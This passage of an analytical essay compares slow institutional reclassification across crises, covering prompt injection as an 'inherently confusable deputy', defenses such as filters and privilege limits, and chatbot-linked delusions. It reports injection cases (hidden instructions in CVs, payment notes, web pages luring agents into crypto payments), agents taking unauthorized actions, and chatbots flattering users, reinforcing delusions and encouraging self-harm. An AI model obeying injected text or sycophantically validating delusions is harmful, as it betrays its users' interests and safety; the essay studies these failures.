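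People who know only the name can also attach it to the wrong problem. Willison complained that a safety document from Meta had defined prompt injection as an attempt to get around content restrictions. That is *jailbreaking*, in which users try to make a model produce something it is trained to refuse. The NCSC was not entirely consistent either. Martin R's *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a second post on August 30, 2023, used a definition that covered both. The distinction matters because training a model to refuse offensive requests does little to stop a stranger's e-mail from diverting an assistant with access to private files.

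### Those who keep the old family

Some institutions still classify prompt injection with the older flaws. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls attacks on AI agents (systems that use a model to take actions as well as write text) "the latest incarnation of an age-old computer security problem," the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, defines prompt injection in nearly the same words. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, accepted the NCSC's advice but thought developers could still learn from the defense against SQL injection.

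They have a good case. CAISI also explains that current agents generally have to combine instructions and data into one input, so its account does not rest on a misunderstanding of how models work. David C himself uses the history of SQL injection to warn that companies may again build a flaw into most of their products and deal with it only after a wave of breaches. The two sides agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about what the category is for. Grouping prompt injection with older injection flaws helps explain how the attacks begin, but it is a poor guide to stopping them.

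The family's vocabulary can mislead on that point. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, maintains a standard catalog of software weaknesses, which lists prompt injection as *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The definition attributes the problem to "the way these prompts are constructed," which implies that a developer could construct them properly. A page meant to link the entry to known defenses lists none, though MITRE describes the page as experimental.

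Still, filing the problem this way has practical uses. By mid-November 2026, the Luxembourg security center CIRCL listed 29 product vulnerabilities under MITRE's entry. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, fixed one of them in October by releasing corrected versions. According to the database GCVE, a user could insert content into an AI agent's instructions and possibly cause commands to run under other users' names. A specific mistake in how a product assembles its prompts can be fixed like any other bug, even if the general weakness cannot.

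### The confused deputy

David C proposed treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy." The *confused deputy* is also an old category, named by the engineer Norm Hardy in *The Confused Deputy*, a nearly true story about the computer company Tymshare in the 1970s. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write to protected files, and users could choose a file for its debugging output. When a user named the company's billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* explains that the compiler had two sources of authority, the user's and its own. The user could not write to the billing file, but the compiler could, and the system checked only the compiler's permission.

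Hardy's remedy was *capabilities*, which are permissions tied to particular files. A user who wants the compiler to write to a file has to hand over permission for that file along with its name. Users can't hand over a permission they don't have, so they can't make the compiler write to the billing file.

This is why David C added "inherently." Designers can cure an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only reduce the risk from a language model. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from a company that sells security tools, takes a more optimistic view and recommends capabilities for AI agents as well. The two positions are fairly close, because capabilities would not stop a hidden line in a CV from misleading the model but would limit what the misled model could do. But capabilities are harder to apply to a model than to a compiler. The compiler received a specific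 request from a specific user, whereas a model that has read the recruiter's instructions and the CV together gives no reliable sign of whose words led to its action.

David C quotes a rule that Willison worked out with Baibhav Bista to deal with this. While a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. A model reading mail from strangers would then have no access to tools that strangers shouldn't control.

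Others prefer a comparison with people. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam likens AI agents to insiders who can be manipulated or coerced. This comparison leads to much the same advice, with an emphasis on monitoring and containment. It also avoids suggesting that a cure exists, since no company expects to make its staff impossible to fool.

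### Filters and limits

People who treat prompt injection as an injection flaw will try to keep malicious text away from the model or neutralize it on the way in, while those who see the model as a confusable deputy will assume that some gets through and ask what the system could then do.

A filter is useful against careless attackers but weak against persistent ones. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Published filters have generally failed when testers adapted their attacks to them, which is why CAISI recommends adaptive tests. David C is especially wary of blocking known phrases, because an instruction can be reworded in endless ways.

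Limits on a system's actions work however an attack is worded. Developers can also match them to the possible damage, which varies far more between systems than the weakness does. If someone deceives the recruiter's software, an unsuitable candidate may get an interview. In a 2023 post, the NCSC imagined a bank's assistant that reads a payment note from a stranger and then sends the customer's money to that stranger. The same model could power both systems, but only the bank needs to require the customer's confirmation before money moves. David C adds that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong tool for the system.

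Limits make a system less useful, however. Willison's example of a tempting product is an assistant that reads and acts on its owner's e-mail. Much of its value comes from combining strangers' messages with the owner's private information and the ability to send things. An assistant that strictly followed his rule could summarize a stranger's message but do little about it without asking. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to hope for a working filter, however they classify prompt injection.

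### How matters stand in late 2026

In June 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that OWASP's Ariel Fogel had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the design of generative AI. In July, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days by exploiting what Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes as the same flaw. The AI Now Institute, a research group, warned that injected text could also turn agents used to check outside code for security problems against their users.

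Criminals are also trying prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. Neither report establishes how often the attacks succeed.

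Official guidance now combines both approaches. On May 1, 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend filters for prompt injection but expect input controls to reduce the risk only partially. They use the term "confused deputy" in an example about a purchasing agent with far more access than it needs, and advise giving agents only the privileges they need for the job. Their strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. They also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defense.

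On August 20, 2026, the NCSC issued interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorized. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it told organizations not to rely solely on safeguards inside the model. It also advised them to run riskier agents in isolated environments, give them narrow, short-lived credentials, and be able to halt them immediately. These measures help whether an outsider misled the agent or it went wrong by itself, so organizations can adopt them without deciding which kind of incident they face. Toyota's brake override similarly helped with several possible causes of unintended acceleration.

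### The three dates

The first clear public evidence against the comparison with SQL injection appeared on September 16, 2022, when Willison published a post explaining that the known fixes did not apply. Preamble had reported the attack earlier, but privately, and discovering an attack is different from discovering that the usual fix fails. Someone who considers a few engineers' doubts insufficient could instead date the evidence from April 13, 2023, when Willison concluded that parameterized prompts might be impossible.

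The official change came on December 8, 2025, when the NCSC told security staff to stop treating prompt injection as a form of code injection. The recognition lag is almost 39 months from the first starting date, or almost 32 from the second. But these figures fit the security profession better than the NCSC, which had already stated the essential difference in an August 2023 post. The agency's own lag, measured to that post, was at most eleven and a half months.

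The NCSC responded to prompt injection before reclassifying it. In August 2023 it was already advising organizations to design systems whose worst outcome they could accept, so its response lag is minus 27 months. The six agencies issued their joint guidance almost five months after the December 2025 statement. The response lag continues for organizations that run agents in critical infrastructure contrary to that guidance.

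## Delusions linked to chatbots: a case where the category is still disputed

Since 2025, doctors, relatives and journalists have described people who became delusional during long conversations with AI chatbots. Some believed the chatbot was conscious and loved them, and others believed it had helped them make a great scientific discovery. A *delusion* is a fixed belief that someone keeps despite strong evidence against it. It is a main symptom of *psychosis*, in which a person loses touch with reality. Many people call these cases "AI psychosis," but specialists disagree about whether they are an old illness with a new subject, a known fault in chatbots, or something new. An institution eventually corrected the category for both West Nile virus and prompt injection. Nobody has done so for the chatbot cases, and their category may not need correcting.

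### A warning, then cases

In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in the journal Schizophrenia Bulletin that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to them. He had tried ChatGPT and had a gut feeling that it was risky, as he recalled in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, but he had no patients to report. In his 2025 editorial *Chatbots and delusions*, he acknowledged that his 2023 warning had been speculation.

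In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work and came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. The New York Times told his story that June, and many others followed. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026, and cites press reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Because people brought these stories to a support group or a newspaper, the numbers can't show how common the problem is or what causes it.

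Doctors then published cases they had examined themselves. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) described a 26-year-old woman in California who became convinced that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. She had never been psychotic, but she had been sleeping badly and was taking a prescribed stimulant, both of which can contribute to psychosis. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) described a Danish student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use. He started using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and moved on to personal questions. Over eight weeks he developed severe *mania*, a state of extreme energy and elation. ChatGPT kept confirming his beliefs that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market well enough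 to protect Europe from American tariffs.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it more *sycophantic*, or inclined to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28 and explained the mistake four days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

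OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update passed its tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. Like the CDC's first antibody panel in New York, the tests could detect only the problems they covered.

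The withdrawal gave people a named fault, sycophancy, to which they could attribute the cases reported in the press over the following months. It did not show that the update had made anyone delusional, and it did not remove sycophancy from GPT-4o, since it only restored the previous version.

### Half a million users a week

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, cited this estimate alongside the company's chief executive's recent claim of 800 million weekly users. The two figures imply about 560,000 people a week.

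The figure is evidence that very many people in this state talk to ChatGPT, but it is little help in judging whether ChatGPT caused their condition. Roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a service with 800 million users would have many psychotic users even if it harmed none of them. The count is also uncertain. OpenAI warned that when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its detector wrongly flagged just 0.05% of healthy users, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false positives.

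### Three explanations and what each predicts

Psychiatrists have a familiar category for delusions about machines. In 1810 John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that people were controlling him with an "air loom" powered by magnetic gases. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) traces such beliefs through 43 sources. In Slovenian hospital records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became more common after the arrival of radio and television. In an American program that treated 228 people with psychosis between 2016 and 2024, about half of those with delusions had one involving technology. On this view, the illness stays the same and its content comes from the surrounding culture. Some patients had delusions about the internet without ever having used it.

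A second explanation is that sycophantic chatbots make delusions worse in vulnerable people. A friend might question a strange idea, but the chatbot agrees and elaborates, so the person returns with a stranger one. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism of this kind, in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's flattery and false statements.

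The remaining possibility is that long conversations with chatbots can produce a new condition, or at least a new class of harm, even in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Unlike a radio, a chatbot replies at any hour and adapts to what the user has already written.

The three explanations call for different responses. If the illness is ordinary psychosis, doctors need to treat it as usual. If sycophancy is making it worse, developers also need to change their models. If long conversations themselves are dangerous, companies might have to limit them for everyone, including people with no known vulnerability. The explanations also make different predictions:

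| Observation | Ordinary psychosis with a new theme | Sycophancy worsening existing vulnerability | New harm from long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset in people with no history | No more common than before chatbots | Some, mostly in people with other risk factors | Common, even without other risk factors |
| Amount of use | Heavy use follows the first symptoms | Risk rises with the amount of agreement | Risk rises with the length of conversations |
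| Stopping use | Little effect | Helps, but many patients still need treatment | Often enough for recovery |
| Differences between models | None in the number of people who fall ill | More harm from more sycophantic models | Harm from any model that holds long conversations |

### People with no history

The best evidence on patients comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) searched its records from December 2022 to April 2026 for terms such as "ChatGPT," and three raters read the notes of patients with psychosis. Of the 73 relevant patients, they judged that 28 had AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use, and that 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, as the first explanation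 would predict.

Of 215,712 people who received mental health care, 28 (0.013%) had AI psychosis, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). It was a first psychotic episode for 61% of them, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. The difference suggests that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness, when they are trying to understand strange new experiences. It is weaker evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, because everyone who develops a psychotic illness has a first episode, whatever the cause.

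The raters also classified the chatbot's role, using a typology by the psychiatrist John Torous and two colleagues. A chatbot can be a *catalyst* that sets off new symptoms, an *amplifier* that strengthens existing ones, a *co-author* that helps build the false story, or merely the *object* of the delusion. The raters judged it an amplifier in 64% of the AI psychosis cases and the object in 21%, with the other two roles accounting for the remaining four patients. This mostly supports the second explanation. But the study covers a single hospital system, nobody has clinically validated the rating scheme, and the records mention a patient's chatbot use only if a clinician asked about it and wrote it down.

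A true rise in first episodes would be better evidence of a new harm. After reading the press reports, Torous expected a wave of patients at his Boston hospital, but he told the Harvard Gazette that it never came (*What to make of AI psychosis*, 2026). That rules out a large effect among the people his hospital serves, but not a small one. About 17 of Vanderbilt's patients were in a first episode, and an increase of that size over more than three years would not show up in a hospital's totals.

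### Time spent and the order of events

The longest record of such conversations is in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose relatives reported it, and used a language model to label 391,562 messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by one of the paper's counts, and more than 80% by another. In 21% of their messages, the chatbots implied that they were conscious or had feelings. After either side expressed romantic interest in a message, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

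This evidence shows what happened in these conversations, but it can't show that longer use raises the risk. The sample contains only people who reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Without a comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, nobody can tell whether the flattery was unusual. The labels also matched the researchers' majority judgment only 78% of the time.

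Heavy chatbot use can also be an effect of illness. People in a manic state sleep little, talk a great deal and have many ideas, so they may spend whole nights with a chatbot. Østergaard argues that the chatbot can then make the mania worse by matching the person's mood and keeping the conversation going. If so, heavy use and mania can each worsen the other, and a simple correlation between hours of use and symptoms would not separate the two effects. Chat logs might separate them, because each message has a date. According to López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, are turning to the logs for this reason. A log can show whether a strange belief appeared before or after the chatbot first encouraged it, but not thoughts the person never typed.

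Chandra and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The user can become confident in a false belief even when the chatbot says only true things. Suppose a man gives his method for predicting the market a 10% chance of being right, and the evidence for and against it is evenly balanced. Each favorable fact is twice as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. If the chatbot mentions only favorable facts and he wrongly assumes that it chooses them fairly, correct arithmetic raises his confidence to 78% after five facts and 93% after seven.

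The simulation shows that a delusional spiral can develop without mental illness or a lying chatbot. It does not show how often this happens to real people, who can also ask a friend or check the market. Since hundreds of millions of people use sycophantic chatbots and few seem to become severely delusional, something about the person or how they use the chatbot probably matters too.

### Recovery and relapse

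The Danish student was free of symptoms and working full time seven months after leaving the hospital. His recovery would fit a harm that ends when the chatbot use ends, but he had received sedatives in the ward, and manic episodes usually end eventually anyway. The Californian woman also recovered, after antipsychotic medication, but relapsed three months later. By then she had stopped the medication and resumed the stimulant, and she was still using chatbots heavily. Any of the three could have caused the relapse.

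*Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes another patient whose AI-linked psychosis occurred together with drug-induced psychosis. A controlled comparison is hard to arrange because no doctor could ethically tell a psychotic patient to keep using a chatbot that seems to be doing harm. Researchers could instead follow patients who stop on their own and compare them with similar patients who do not.

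### Differences between models

Models differ in how they respond to delusions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested several models in scripted 12-step conversations with a simulated user who becomes more delusional. All tended to reinforce the delusions, but to varying degrees. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Network, 2026), Elaine Shen and colleagues had clinicians rate ChatGPT's answers to psychotic and ordinary prompts without knowing which version had written them. All three versions often gave inappropriate answers to the psychotic prompts, though GPT-5 did better than the free product. OpenAI's own clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations.

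*DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on 677 conversation histories built from the logs of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) found four distinct patterns in how models behaved as a user's delusions grew. These tests are good evidence that developers can reduce the fault, but they measure only what chatbots write, so they can't show whether chatbots make people ill.

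The closest thing to evidence from patients is that 24 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with about 16 if cases had arrived evenly over the period. But chatbot use grew quickly in those years, and clinicians had more reason to ask about it after the press reports of 2025. Publicity similarly raised the number of complaints about Toyotas. A stronger test would compare illness rates among users of different models over the same months, but only the companies have the data to try this.

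On present evidence, the best explanation for most documented clinical cases is that sycophantic chatbots worsened an existing vulnerability. Ordinary psychosis better explains the delusions about AI in patients who hadn't used it. Given cases like the Danish student's, chatbots could still cause a new kind of harm in a small number of people, and three years of records from one hospital system can't rule that out.

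### Clinicians, companies and courts

Clinicians mostly file these events under existing diagnoses. The Danish student had a manic episode with delusions, and his doctors could treat it without deciding what ChatGPT had contributed. Some clinicians now ask about chatbots, which is the main change in their practice. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, advises psychiatrists to regularly ask patients how they use AI and how much. Østergaard wants people who know they are prone to psychosis or bipolar disorder to be very careful with chatbots, and wants governments to require psychological safety tests before a chatbot goes on sale.

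OpenAI has used two categories. In the spring of 2025 it treated the GPT-4o update as a fault in the model. In October it introduced the mental health figures by saying that such symptoms are "universally present in human societies" and that more users mean more such conversations. This is the ordinary-psychosis explanation. OpenAI still acted as if the model could do harm. It retrained ChatGPT to avoid affirming delusional beliefs, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, and added psychiatric emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests.

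Lawyers see the same conversations as harm done by a company. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included allegations of dependency, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general demanded that chatbot developers protect users from "sycophantic and delusional outputs." A court can decide whether a company is legally responsible for one person's injury without settling what causes most cases, as in the Toyota trial over Jean Bookout's crash. A verdict for or against OpenAI would therefore not settle whether chatbots are generally harmless or whether they cause a new illness.

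The legal category seems to matter even if the medical one never changes, because a company can be at fault for a chatbot's harmful reply whatever illness the user has. In Moore and colleagues' logs, chatbots encouraged or enabled self-harm in reply to about 10% of the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts.

### The label "AI psychosis"

The name "AI psychosis" has helped people find one another and report what happened, and has given researchers a term to search for. Clinicians at Vanderbilt began their study after noticing more patients with delusions involving AI. In September 2026, the American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* described psychologists who were pressing for safeguards.

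The term "AI psychosis" has led people to assume a cause that nobody has established. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, use it only as a description and say they are not proposing a new syndrome. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, prefer "AI-induced psychosis" because it points more precisely to the cause, but then say they do not mean "induced" causally. They list four conditions that the reports may include, among them strong but not psychotic beliefs that a chatbot has reinforced, and concede that these can't be reliably distinguished from existing reports.

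Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions," which names a symptom without implying a diagnosis. That is sensible when no doctor has examined the person. Either label can still cover both a patient who fears AI and one whom a chatbot has encouraged for weeks, though only the second would benefit from a change to the chatbot.

Much of the writing has been about what to call the problem and how it might work. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots with simulated users.

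### Why there is no end date

OpenAI recognized its fault within two days of finishing the release of the GPT-4o update. It introduced broader measures for psychosis and mania about six months later.

Even the starting date is uncertain. Østergaard's warning of August 2023 was a prediction, so it can't count as evidence that the ordinary diagnosis was wrong. If long conversations turn out to cause a new kind of harm, the press reports of June 2025 would be a reasonable starting date, and by early December 2026 the recognition lag would be almost 18 months. If the ordinary diagnosis is right, there is no lag to measure, and the people announcing a new illness have made the opposite error, false novelty, as many did with Toyota's electronics.

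Because the category has not changed, a response lag cannot be calculated. Companies and clinicians have still acted, since asking patients about chatbots and training models to disagree are useful under more than one explanation. To settle the category, researchers would need to record people's chatbot use before they fall ill and then follow them, including those who stay well. Because severe cases are so rare, the study would have to be very large or concentrate on people already at high risk, and the second design would reveal little about people with no known vulnerability.

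## What lengthened and what shortened the delay

Seven of the delays can be measured, ranging from about 52 minutes to more than three years. The table lists them by length, followed by the two cases without a measurable lag.

| Case | First filing | Later filing | Evidence; official change; response | Recognition lag; response lag | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackings, US air defense | Ordinary hijacking | Air attack | 8:46:40; 9:39; 10:31 on September 11, 2001 | About 52 minutes; 52 minutes | More planes hit buildings |
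| Covid-19, identity of the virus | Pneumonia of no identified type | New coronavirus | December 31, 2019; January 9, 2020; January 23, 2020 | 9 days; 14 days | Laboratories identified the virus |
| West Nile, CDC | St. Louis encephalitis | West Nile virus | September 3, 1999; September 27; September 3 (spraying) | 24 days; minus 24 days | Several laboratories tested birds and people |
| Covid-19, UK strategy | Epidemic to manage under the influenza plan | Epidemic to suppress | January 20, 2020; March 23; May 28 | 63 days; 66 days | The epidemic kept growing |
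| Covid-19, WHO on transmission | Droplets and surfaces | Aerosols too | March 28, 2020; April 30, 2021; November 2020 (ventilation advice) | 398 days; minus 5 to 6 months | Infections that droplets could hardly explain |
| Financial crisis, Federal Reserve | Contained problem, then a shortage of cash | Crisis of the whole financial system | August 9, 2007; October 8, 2008; October 14, 2008 (bank capital) | 14 months; 6 days | Lehman's failure and the run that followed |
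| Prompt injection, security profession | Relative of SQL injection | Deputy that can always be confused | September 16, 2022; December 8, 2025; August 2023 (design advice) | Almost 39 months; minus 27 months | Nobody found a cure like the old one |
| Toyota | Electronic fault, in the view of critics | Trapped or sticking pedals and drivers' errors | No single date; February 2011; October 2009 (recall) | None, because the regulator never adopted the critics' view | NASA's study and crash recorders |
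| Delusions linked to chatbots | Ordinary psychosis | Undecided | June 2025 at the earliest; none; none | Almost 18 months so far if the harm is new, otherwise none | Nothing yet |

A longer delay did not always do more damage. On September 11, even a delay of less than an hour was too long, because three of the four hijacked planes had crashed by 9:39. In New York, a 24-day delay made little difference to the spraying.

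### Six possible causes

The cases suggest six reasons why an institution might keep the wrong category. The next table compares each reason with the seven measured delays. The entries are judgments, and another reader might change a few.

| Case | Looked like a known type | Tests covered only known causes | Evidence split between bodies | Old response partly worked | One profession in control | New label costly |
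|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Identity of the Covid-19 virus | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Unclear |
| West Nile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UK strategy | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| WHO on transmission | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal Reserve | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

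Every new crisis looked like a known one, so resemblance may explain why a delay happened but not why one lasted nine days and another three years. Resemblance can still be disastrous. According to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, doctors in West Africa misdiagnosed Ebola for months in the outbreak that began in 2013 and killed more than 11,000 people. In Wuhan, the new pneumonia resembled many others, but officials avoided a wrong diagnosis by filing it as unexplained. With Toyota, resemblance helped the new explanation, a faulty computer, because a trapped pedal or a foot on the wrong pedal can also feel to a driver like a car that speeds up by itself.

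Tests that could identify only known causes clearly prolonged the West Nile misdiagnosis, because adding the right virus to the panel took about a day. The Fed's forecasting models had a similar gap, as did the WHO's review of airborne spread, which counted only live virus found in the air as evidence. But prompt injection shows that a good test isn't enough. Willison reported a failed attempt at the standard fix within days of naming the weakness, yet for three years many specialists still expected that fix to work. OpenAI, by contrast, had no release test that covered sycophancy in GPT-4o, but it recognized the fault within days because the public was using the model.

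Scattered evidence delayed institutions less than the New York outbreak suggests. In the three longest delays, the people concerned largely had the same evidence. The Fed's policymakers had the same data, the doubts about prompt injection were on a public blog, and scientists had published their case for airborne spread. Where the evidence was scattered, as in New York, the institution changed its mind soon after someone put it together. Scattered evidence may still be delaying an answer about chatbots, since the companies have the conversations and the hospitals have the patients. It probably also prolonged suspicion of Toyota's electronics, because outsiders could not examine the confidential material behind the official study.

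Two causes separate the long delays from the short ones. In all three long delays, the old response partly worked and one profession dominated the interpretation. Keeping one's distance reduced infections, emergency loans eased the strain on banks, and filters stopped careless attackers. These partial successes gave officials less reason to doubt how they had classified the crisis. Only New York had one cause without the other, so it is hard to tell which matters more. Spraying worked there too, but veterinarians, wildlife pathologists and virologists from several agencies were all involved, and the wrong diagnosis lasted 24 days. This is weak evidence that dominance by one profession matters more.

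Control by one profession is dangerous when its usual concepts leave out the actual cause. A profession can overlook a cause even after someone important mentions it. The Federal Reserve published 1,000 to 1,500 documents a year, and VoxEU found that very few discussed risks to the financial system as a whole, before or after the crisis. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, recognized some of the problems in a 2005 speech, but the concern did not last. Still, insiders were often the first to see the mistake. Dudley worked for the Fed, and Willison and David C came from the same field as the developers they were correcting. At Toyota, the regulator's specialists were mostly right and the outsiders mostly wrong.

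### The cost of a new label

Officials may also avoid a label because of what it would oblige them to do. The shortage of respirators gave the WHO a reason to do this, and the fear of a bank run gave the Fed one. But Britain abandoned its influenza strategy after 63 days even though the alternative was a lockdown, so the prospect of drastic measures does not always cause a long delay.

Weick's theory of sensemaking implies that an institution will be slowest to give up the assumptions it has defended in public. The WHO fits this prediction. It had called the airborne explanation misinformation, and it avoided the word "airborne" even after it began to promote ventilation. The other cases fit poorly. The CDC and the Fed had also stated their first categories in public, and each gave its category up within a month of the first evidence against it. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection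 is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection in a blog post, two years after suggesting that it might become the "SQL injection of the future." Stating a category in public evidently doesn't commit an institution to it for long. Publicly attacking the alternative may do so, though the WHO is the only example here.

Outbreak records offer some evidence about the fear of blame. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) divides outbreaks into four groups by how democratic the country was. In the most democratic group, the median time was 17 days to discovery and 23 days to public communication, a difference of six days. In the least democratic group, the medians were ten days and more than 32, a difference of over 22. The differences in the two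 middle groups were 8.5 and 12 days. This is what one would expect if some governments know about outbreaks and keep quiet. The evidence is rough, because subtracting two medians does not give the typical wait between discovery and public communication, and the countries differ in many other ways.

*Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* found that outbreak reports came faster where more people used the internet and the press was freer. It gives the example of SARS, which China reported to the WHO on February 11, 2003. China later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun 87 days earlier, on November 16, 2002.

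### Trainees in a simulated emergency

Psychologists call it a *fixation error* when someone fails to revise a diagnosis as evidence against it comes in. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) draws on research by De Keyser and Woods (1990), among others, which found that people become less open to new evidence as their current explanation comes to seem more plausible. The effect is strongest for evidence that contradicts the explanation.

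Jenny Rudolph had observed this in 39 advanced trainees in anesthesia. Each treated a computer-controlled mannequin in a fully equipped operating room. The mannequin represented a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Her blood oxygen began to fall because mucus was partly blocking her breathing tube. An asthma attack and a collapsed lung were also plausible explanations, but some of the evidence contradicted each of them.

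Only seven of the 39 trainees solved the problem, all from a group of nine who considered about five diagnoses and took three or four steps to test or treat each. Eleven others settled on a wrong diagnosis early and returned to it ten times on average. Seventeen considered six diagnoses on average, more than any other group, but took only one or two steps on each before moving on. Two trainees hardly got started.

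Advice to keep an open mind might have helped the 11 trainees who fixated, but it would not have helped the 17 who already had plenty of alternatives. Rudolph sorted the trainees partly by how they worked, so the sorting itself explains some of the differences between the groups. But failure was clearly common both among those who doubted too little and those who doubted too much.

Morrison and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain the pattern. A simulated doctor considers one leading diagnosis at a time and gives less weight to new evidence the more plausible that diagnosis seems. Meanwhile a rival diagnosis gradually becomes more attractive and replaces the leading one if it catches up. The first three diagnoses are wrong and the fourth is right. If confidence strongly reduces attention to evidence, the doctor never gives up the first diagnosis. If confidence has very little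 effect, the doctor rejects even the correct diagnosis, because a rival overtakes it before tests can confirm it. Between these extremes, the doctor drops the wrong diagnoses and keeps the right one.

In the same model, faster testing lets a doctor who changes diagnosis too readily still find the right one. The researchers varied the time needed to take steps from one minute to 16 and found that a small change in that time could decide whether the doctor recognized the right answer. An institution with slow tests would therefore need to keep each explanation longer before dropping it than one with quick tests. However, the researchers designed the model to reproduce Rudolph's results, so matching those results does not confirm the model.

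The experiment is also an imperfect guide to new kinds of crisis. Anesthetists learn about blocked breathing tubes in training, so the trainees had to move from one known diagnosis to another. They also had minutes to act and didn't need anyone's permission. More recent work is not a much better guide. *Positive Affect Is Associated With Reduced Fixation in a Realistic Medical Simulation* (2017) linked good mood to less fixation, but in only 12 anesthetists. *No simple fix for fixation errors* applied results from laboratory puzzles that induce fixation, and it too dealt with individual doctors rather than institutions.

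### How fast health agencies discover outbreaks

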